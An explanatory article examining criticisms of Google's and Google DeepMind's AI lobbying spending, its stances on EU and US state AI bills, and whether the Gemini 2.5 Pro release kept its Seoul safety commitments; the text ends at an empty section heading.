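# Criticisms of Google's and Google DeepMind's AI lobbying and governance record

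## What Google spends on political influence, and what the figures show

Google, an American technology company owned by the holding company Alphabet, is one of the largest corporate lobbyists in both Washington and Brussels. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was formed in 2023, when Google merged its Google Brain research team with DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in 2014. The laboratory builds the Gemini family of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Its head, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, has publicly warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, speaks for the company on policy.

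Critics argue that Google buys more influence over lawmakers than a private company should have. They say it resists binding rules, meaning legal duties that a public authority can enforce with penalties, although its own leaders' warnings imply a need for them. They also say it has broken safety promises that it made in public. Since June 2026, when Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI, critics have also argued that it wants a regulator it could dominate.

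The criticism about political influence involves the most figures. They have to be interpreted carefully because neither the American nor the European disclosure system shows how much a company spends on lobbying on AI.

### What the disclosure records contain

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their lobbying expenses every quarter. Outside lobbying firms also report what each client paid them. The company's own figure should already include those payments, so adding the two together counts the same money twice. The law covers contact with federal officials and the preparation for it. Companies don't have to name employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying, so a chief executive can meet senators without being listed as a lobbyist. Filers also choose among three accounting methods, one based on the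 Act's own definitions and two on the tax code, so two companies' totals may not be directly comparable.

Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 20 July, gives a single figure for all lobbying expenses, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. The report lists 19 issue areas and mentions AI by name under seven of them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act appears under consumer safety, the GAIN AI Act under foreign relations, several worker-training bills under labour, and a bill on the transparency of AI foundation models under science. The report also covers H-1B visas, undersea cables, the opioid crisis and digital services taxes. The form has no field for whether the company supported or opposed a bill, and the report doesn't mention DeepMind by name.

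Outside firms' reports are no more detailed. The Madison Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reported a single sum of $45,000 from Google for that quarter, covering work on antitrust, copyright, privacy, net neutrality, data centres and AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Government analysts counted almost $130 million in payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025. Because some fees cover several issues, as the Madison Group's does, such a total must either count the full value of contracts that mention AI among other things or guess at AI's share.

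The European Union runs a looser system. Its Transparency Register is a public database in which lobbyists declare their budgets and staff. Joining is voluntary, and the register imposes no fines for wrong entries. Companies give their annual spending as a band, such as €500,000 to €599,999. They must update it at least once a year but on no fixed date, so two companies' current entries can cover different years. The register also defines lobbying broadly, including indirect work such as commissioning studies, which makes its figures hard to compare with US ones.

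### Washington

Issue One, an American group that campaigns for political reform, adds up the federal filings each quarter. The table combines its totals for the first half of 2026, from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The more exact first-quarter totals for Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), a report on the same analysis.

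| Company | January–March ($m) | April–June ($m) | Half-year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet | 4.13 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Alphabet is a clear second in this group, and it also trailed the leaders in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $13.10 million on lobbying that year, compared with $17.89 million for Amazon and $26.29 million for Meta.

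Axios reports lower figures for Google. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for the first quarter, and its *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for the second. The half-year total of about $6.5 million is roughly $3 million less than Issue One's figure for Alphabet. This is probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, as Munis notes, and Issue One adds those filings together while Axios counts only Google's. Microsoft has a smaller gap of the same kind. Neither figure is wrong, but a critic who compares the Alphabet total with an older Google total will see an increase that didn't happen.

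Google's lobbying spending has been fairly flat across comparable periods. It spent $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as the $3.6 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports for the third quarter of 2025. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, also describes the company's half-year total as about level with previous years. Spending has surged at the younger firms. Anthropic's first-quarter spending more than quadrupled in a year, while Alphabet's rose by about $400,000, or some 11%.

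Google spent less than $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, since Meta spent that amount and was the biggest spender in Big Tech, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, over a third more than the $4.4 million total from Issue One's figures for the same three companies, although both groups used the same public filings.

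Campaign groups often express such sums per day. Alphabet's $4.13 million and $5.3 million add up to $9.43 million for January to June, or about $52,000 a day over 181 days. Issue One calculates a half-year total of $41.8 million, or more than $230,000 a day, for the companies it tracks and the trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their behalf.

The daily rate depends heavily on which days are counted. In an earlier Issue One analysis, Minkin (2025) divided the $50 million that seven companies had spent in nine months by the number of days Congress was in session, and got nearly $400,000 a day. Per calendar day, the figure is about $183,000. Tech lobbying rose by 10% between 2025 and 2026 in Issue One's comparison of the same organisations over the same months, but comparing the earlier $400,000 headline with the later $230,000 one would suggest a fall of more than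 40%. A daily rate also doesn't show what the lobbying was about, and a good part of the $230,000 went on fights over children's online safety and the ownership of TikTok, which have little to do with frontier AI.

Headcounts need the same caution. Issue One counts 111 Alphabet lobbyists in the second quarter, up from 88 in the first and more than Meta's 86. That is about one for every five members of Congress. But Google's own report for the quarter lists seven people, so most of the 111 must work for outside firms or file for other parts of Alphabet. Some of them divide their time among clients, so the total doesn't mean that 111 people work full time for Google. The Madison Group, for example, assigned two lobbyists to Google's business for its $45,000. Hiring many firms does give Google access to each firm's former officials and contacts on Capitol Hill.

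### Brussels

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, track lobbying spending in Brussels, roughly as Issue One does in Washington. In October 2025 they put the tech industry's declared spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year. Their next study, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (June 2026), gives €73 million. This figure is lower because it counts only the sector's 23 biggest spenders, leaving out every organisation that declared less than €1 million, while the October figure covers the whole sector.

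For the June study, the two groups took every company and trade association with declared lobbying spending of at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026. They excluded lobbying and law firms to avoid counting money twice, and removed 16 entries that looked implausibly high, mostly from obscure organisations with no Brussels office and few or no recorded meetings. The remaining 173 organisations, across all industries, declared a combined €381.75 million. The researchers used the lower end of the range when a company had declared one, so the totals tend to understate spending. Tech spent the most of any sector, ahead of finance at €66.75 million and energy at €52 million, and its biggest spenders had raised their budgets by 57.8% since 2020.

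Google raised its declared lobbying budget by €1 million in the year to May 2026, one of the larger increases in any industry. Amazon, Apple, Meta and the chipmaker Qualcomm have had the largest increases in tech since 2020. The smallest of those was €3.25 million, so Google's increase over that period must have been smaller. Meta now declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

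The register is unreliable in both directions, so how far to trust these declarations is an open question. Campaigners suspect widespread under-reporting, and their examples, which include Danone and the airline KLM but not Google, are persuasive. But when they complained to the register's secretariat in 2025, the corrections that followed mostly lowered the total. Of €47.7 million in changes, only €2.45 million were additions. The rest came from organisations that had declared too much or should not have been in the data at all.

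Meetings are a more direct sign of access than budgets. Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with officials of the European Parliament and Commission than any single European company, according to a Financial Times analysis that Kitson (2026) summarised in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. The analysis does not separate out meetings about AI, and Google has much other business in Brussels, including a dispute over its compliance with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

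One set of meetings did concern AI directly. The Commission held five workshops to gauge reactions before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would loosen parts of the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. These figures cover business in general and don't measure Google's own part, but they are better evidence than any lobbying budget of whose objections officials hear while drafting.

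### Elections and the states

Federal lobbying reports do not cover spending on state politics or campaigns. In California, where Google has its headquarters and legislators have been unusually active on AI, the company gave $5 million to California Leads, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). That is more than Alphabet reported spending on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

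Google's spending was part of a wider push by the tech industry. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that Google, Meta and other tech interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Tech money fully or partly funded five of the ten biggest-spending committees. A fifth of the outside money is a large share for one industry, and state legislators have more reason to notice it than members of Congress because they campaign with far smaller budgets.

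Google's role is harder to determine at the federal level. According to Issue One, tech companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterm elections by April 2026. The group doesn't break the total down by donor, so it doesn't show whether Google contributed.

### From spending to influence

In Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), Alix Fraser, the group's vice president of advocacy, called the industry's conduct "pay-to-play politics, plain and simple." In the episode most relevant to Google, Issue One says the White House intervened to spare Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta from having to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. If so, it was a real favour, but it is unclear whether lobbying money secured it, since both men can also contact the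 president directly. The hearing was also about child safety, not AI.

Some years ago Google moved its lobbying into a subsidiary, and critics objected that the change would keep its executives' lobbying out of its disclosure reports. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large platforms, includes Google's reply that the move was a technical change that "fully complies with disclosure laws." William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited the American Bar Association's manual on lobbying, called it "a shell game". He argued that the subsidiary acts only for Google, so the reports should cover the employees of both. If he is right, the official figures understate Google's lobbying by the value of its executives' time, and executives may be its most effective lobbyists.

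A broader defence is that Google is not unusual in spending money on political influence. Michael Beckel, who directs Issue One's work on money in politics, partly agrees, and told Munis that companies in every sector want friends in Washington who will listen to them. Tech companies add that the growing volume of state regulation could stifle their industry, and a company that believes this has every right to tell legislators so. Not all the money opposes regulation, either. POGO's report notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". To tell which side Google is on, one needs to know what it asked for, which a spending total doesn't show.

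Google's spending is good evidence of its access and priorities. A company that pays for 111 lobbyists and holds more meetings in Brussels than any European firm will get a hearing, and the bills listed in its filings are a fair guide to what it is watching. Tracing a particular decision back to the spending is much harder. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the Digital Omnibus closely matched the demands of Big Tech and its trade associations, which suggests influence. But the Commission had also been under pressure to deregulate since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and that pressure could have produced much the same text. The link to spending is even less clear in a case involving Google itself. In March 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on the company under the Digital Markets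 Act. According to LobbyControl, the reported motive was fear of retaliation from the American government, a form of pressure that would not appear in even an accurate declaration of Google's lobbying budget.

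## What Google has asked of lawmakers, set beside its leaders' warnings

Critics often say that Google's positions on AI law don't fit what its best-known scientist tells the public. Set out as an argument, the charge runs:

1. Google DeepMind's leaders believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and is only a few years away.
2. A risk that large and that near calls for binding rules.
3. Google has worked against binding rules.

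Critics therefore conclude that Google's conduct doesn't match its warnings. Such a mismatch wouldn't require bad faith, since researchers and lobbyists at the same company can hold different views. The warnings are easy to document, and Hassabis has accepted that safety testing should eventually be compulsory. Most of the dispute is about whether Google has worked against binding rules, and the answer varies a good deal from one law to the next.

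### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

Hassabis has continued to give warnings in his new job. On 1 December 2026 he shared a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human instruction. Hassabis added that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were vital, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In October he called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just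 the beginning* (2026) quotes him as saying that such incidents could become major within the next couple of years unless companies and governments do more to secure these systems.

Hassabis's fullest statement is his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He expected that frontier models, which already cause cybersecurity problems, might soon pose nuclear and biological threats too, and he foresaw a need for safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves. In May, he had told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. In June, at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business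 (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation".

These warnings are not predictions of disaster. Hassabis calls his outlook "cautious optimism" and thinks developers can solve the technical risks if they give themselves enough time, which he thinks they currently don't. But he appears to think catastrophe is possible, since in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

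In his essay, Hassabis proposes that laboratories submit their models for testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become mandatory before a frontier model could be released in the United States.

Google's policy department published a white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a month before Hassabis's essay. The paper proposes rules for frontier models, but it also calls failing to gain the benefits of AI "the greatest risk of all", a claim that would seem out of place in the essay.

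### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

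Google said in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but Kent Walker wrote that the Code and the Act risked slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI. He objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law and to steps that slow approvals (Kroet, 2025). Meta was then the only American tech giant to have refused to sign. Google signed the whole Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

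Google's complaints were also milder than some from European industry. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the heads of leading European companies had asked that month for a two-year pause in implementing the rules.

Google's decision to sign the Code is evidence against the claim that it resists every binding rule, but weaker evidence that it wanted the Act's rules. The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days after the announcement, and would have applied to Google even if it had not signed. The Code gave Google a recognised way to comply with them.

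### The Digital Omnibus

In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue in detail that industry shaped the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's plan to loosen EU digital rules. They compare the Commission's wording with lobbying papers from companies and trade associations. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), their study traced eight major changes, seven of which closely match industry positions.

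The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In a paper dated 16 August 2025, Google asked the German government to support an exemption for requests that would take "a disproportionate effort" to answer. The German government went on to lobby for limits on access requests, and the European Commission proposed some. The Commission's text would let a company refuse when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both exemptions would weaken the right of access, but the Commission's depends on the person's motives rather than the effort needed to answer.

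The Commission's proposal more closely matches a request from DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include all the big American platforms. DigitalEurope asked the Commission to clarify that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, is not personal data when the recipient can't reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed much the same thing. Google's membership connects it to that request, but members don't necessarily agree with all of the association's positions.

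Even a close match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, so the Commission had a legal reason to revisit the definition of personal data. Other interests also wanted some of the changes, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves conclude that insurers, rather than tech companies, were mainly responsible for the weaker limits on automated decisions. The two groups also started from changes the Commission made and looked for earlier requests that resembled them. Without a count of the requests the Commission ignored, the number of matches is weak evidence of how often lobbying works. Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after a meeting with Google, or distinctive wording that appeared first in a Google paper.

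The study cites one document that comes closer to showing influence. In papers that surfaced in a court case, Google described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU proposal on the privacy of electronic communications, working with other companies behind the scenes. However, lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their successes to their employers. Google did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited it to answer the campaigners' allegations about the Omnibus, according to the centre's *EU* page on the dispute.

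Even if Google did shape the Omnibus, that would do little to support the charge of inconsistency. Cookies, access requests and the definition of personal data have almost nothing to do with engineered pandemics or losing control of an AI system. The main change to the AI Act in the Commission's proposal was a delay to the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A person can fear catastrophe from frontier models and still want looser rules on these matters.

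### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Google, in its own name, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set a binding rule on catastrophic risk. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could help cause mass casualties or highly damaging cyberattacks. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.

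Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers lengthy letters that said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them. Legislators had strengthened the protections that summer, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for better protection. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including some from Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity to urge Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Their letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

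Trade associations went further than Google. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the mass-casualty harms in the bill as "theoretical" and cited research concluding that large language models pose no existential threat. That position contradicts Hassabis's warnings, but it would be wrong to attribute it to Google without evidence that the company shared it. Google's own complaint about California's business climate doesn't deny the danger. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which also requested a veto, was more moderate than NetChoice. It agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but objected that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and made developers liable regardless of fault.

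The bill also had critics outside the industry. After late amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". In an earlier letter to Wiener, they had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, which was much the same worry as Google's. Anthropic, which competes with Google and had as much reason to fear the costs, instead offered its support in return for amendments.

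Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law that autumn. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to report on each new model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It sets no safety standard of its own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

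Opposition weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators dropped a requirement that companies undergo independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use of their models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

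In its June 2026 white paper, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. That description fits SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but Google named none of them. It also did not say whether it gave its support while legislators were still deciding or only once a law was certain to pass.

The paper shows that Google had come to accept much of what SB 53 requires. Google proposes that every frontier developer publish a safety plan with risk thresholds, measures to secure unreleased models, procedures for critical incidents and internal oversight, all of which SB 53 covers. It also proposes annual independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had removed nine months earlier. The auditors would report confidentially to a new industry-funded body under federal supervision.

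### Preemption

Google has been clearer about which level of government should regulate. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan, it asked the administration to support preemption, under which federal law would override state laws on frontier models. The June 2026 paper is softer, acknowledging Google's support for state initiatives but arguing that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security because of its capabilities and access to intelligence.

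Whether preemption would weaken regulation depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law that required testing before release would be stricter than SB 53, but one that overrode state laws and left its own standards for later would remove duties that companies already have. Google's paper describes a federal regime in some detail but does not make it a condition that state laws stay in force until that regime is in place. This omission matters if, as Hassabis believes, little time is left.

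### Lobbying through other groups

Google's position on a bill can be hard to find even when it is lobbying heavily. For example, AB 566, a 2025 California bill on privacy rather than AI, required web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share a user's personal information. Google had an obvious interest in the bill because it makes the most widely used browser and earns much of its money from advertising, but it took no public position.

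The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* revealed that Google organised opposition to AB 566 behind the scenes. In April 2025 the company emailed small-business owners, including one in Rhode Island, to warn that the bill would make it harder for them to reach customers with online ads. It asked them to sign a petition from the Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small businesses and lists Google and Amazon as funders. Google had used the same tactic in 2024 against an earlier version of the bill, which Newsom vetoed. Josh Lowenthal, the assemblyman who wrote AB 566, didn't know about the 2025 campaign until reporters asked him about it.

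State filings gave an incomplete account of Google's lobbying. Google reported no payments to the Connected Commerce Council for lobbying. It did report paying almost $100,000 that year to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, and $2,500 to TechNet, which also opposed the bill. Google had registered to lobby on 17 bills and had stated a position on one of them.

The campaign was legal, and recruiting customers or business partners is an old tactic that Uber, Lyft and Meta have also used. The council says small businesses are genuinely worried about their advertising. It is unclear how much the campaign achieved. Lowenthal delayed the bill's start date to 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies, but credited input from unnamed "colleagues and stakeholders". The bill then passed and Newsom signed it.

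The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also sought changes to SB 53 in 2025. Google's payments to them don't show that it wanted those changes, because both groups lobby on many bills. The chamber's spokesman declined to answer The Markup's question about the money. But the AB 566 case shows that Google's public silence on a bill isn't evidence of neutrality. Reporters found the browser campaign because Google had emailed people who were willing to talk. A quieter request to a trade association about an AI bill would be much harder to detect.

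### Google's defence and how far the charge holds

Google's standard reply is that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." On this view, opposing a bad bill is part of taking the risk seriously. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who thinks AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon may also think that a particular bill tests for the wrong things or punishes developers for misuse they couldn't have prevented. They may prefer a single national regulator with access to classified intelligence over separate rules in each state. The members of Congress who criticised SB 1047 weren't selling AI models, so concern about its drafting can't have been only a cover for profit.

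The difficulty with this defence is that waiting for a better law may take too long. Wiener told startup founders in 2024 that he had no confidence that the federal government would act. Two years later, Google was still suggesting that federal policymakers "consider" a new regulator. Hassabis wants to move much faster, and told Axios in July that the new body should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If AGI may be only four years away, a two-year wait uses up much of the time available. Acting early also has risks, since a badly designed law can be hard to repeal and may commit regulators to tests that stop being useful. That worry applies much more to SB 1047, with its testing duties and liability, than to SB 53, which mostly makes companies publish their own safety plans and keep to them.

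The charge that Google works against binding rules is therefore too broad. Google signed the EU's Code in full, and by June 2026 it was asking for federal duties much like those in SB 53. Its opposition to SB 1047 supports a narrower criticism. Google's leaders were already warning about extreme risks when the company opposed that bill, the strictest American bill aimed at those risks, and its best-known objection was about California's appeal as a place to do business. Google has described its support for the three later state laws only in general terms. Dated letters to legislators, naming the bills and the amendments Google wanted, would show whether it helped those laws pass or accepted them afterwards.

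## Google's safety promises compared with its conduct

Google tells lawmakers that AI needs good regulation and that bad regulation would do harm. Until good regulation arrives, the public has to rely largely on voluntary public commitments that no authority can enforce. Google made several in 2023 and 2024. Critics consider its record on these commitments when judging its lobbying, because a company that asks lawmakers to hold off is asking to be trusted in the meantime.

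Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, argued in Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that if developers kept failing to meet their voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies couldn't avoid. He was responding to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is still the best-documented case against Google.

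### What Google promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are voluntary promises that 16 AI companies, including Google, made at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on the first day. Two of the main news reports on the dispute, one by TIME and the other by Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrongly date the summit to February 2024.

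Four of the promises matter here:

- Companies will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses.
- Under paragraph I, they will assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII, they will be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
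- Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The text sets no deadline for any report on a model.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

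Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long by Nolan's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google added this first report on 28 April, with 17 pages of test results, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. The technical report followed in late June, three months after the model's public release.

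On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. (The group's page now lists 63.) PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". It asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign, so the signatures show political concern rather than the findings of a parliamentary inquiry.

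In TIME's article on the letter, Google disclosed that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, only after the release on 25 March.

### The alleged breaches, checked against the text

The best-known complaint is that Google published the safety report late. Judged by the wording of Google's promise, it is one of the weaker complaints, because Google promised to report publicly but set no deadline, and it did eventually report. Still, a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the public had been using this model for 34 days before Google published the detailed results.

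Google's earlier promises were more specific about what its reports would contain. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Nolan and Kahn judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 16 April model card seems to have too little detail to meet it, though the pages added on 28 April bring it much closer.

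Giving the British institute late access probably didn't break the letter of Google's commitment on testing before release. Paragraph I requires the company to assess the risks itself, and nobody has produced evidence that Google failed to. The words "as appropriate" leave it a lot of discretion over outside evaluations. The text also gives the British institute no special claim. It defines a company's home government by where its headquarters are, so Google's is that of the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

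Sharing the model with the institute only after release did remove much of the benefit of having such an institute, because it couldn't warn anyone about a problem beforehand. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME's article doesn't date their access, so it's unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before its public release. Late access was not a new problem. Four leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the institute test models before release, but by April 2024 three of them reportedly hadn't done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

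The strongest charge concerns paragraph VIII. In April 2025 Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google didn't answer. Its update of 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them or saying whether any government was involved. Google explained the British institute's part only in August, five months after the release. Refusing to say whether a government has tested a model is hard to reconcile with paragraph VIII, which specifically includes governments among the outside parties whose role Google promised to explain. Google could argue that the paragraph covers its general process and not every model, and that mentioning outside testers was enough. The exception for commercial secrets is a weak defence, since Google gave the names to a magazine after the letter drew attention to them.

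### Google's defence

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks as part of their development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that statement is misleading unless the reader also knows when UK AISI got access. It may be accurate for the later versions that Google released in May and June.

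Google also argued that the March release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a model card with the production version. This argument has some merit, because developers often learn about a model's faults from a small group of early users, and the Seoul commitments don't define deployment.

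But the release was no longer limited by the time of Doshi's interview. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Google's April model card had also called the March model a "Preview", but Google renamed it "Experimental" in a footnote to the May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*. A model that anyone can use poses the same risks to the public whatever its label, so the parliamentarians were right to reject this defence.

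In Google's defence, several rivals did no better. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first card. It issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. TIME also reported that xAI had published nothing on Grok 4. However, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, nine days before TIME's article but still weeks after the model's July launch.

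The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, compared what companies had disclosed about tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rates the detail of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on biological and chemical risks as "moderate" and that of Claude 4 Opus, Anthropic's model, as "high". The Chinese company DeepSeek had disclosed nothing for its R1 model. Google was therefore far from the worst, and Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because it was close by. That makes the campaign look selective, but it doesn't affect whether Google kept its promise. If most of the industry falls short, the case for relying on voluntary commitments gets weaker.

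### Later Gemini models

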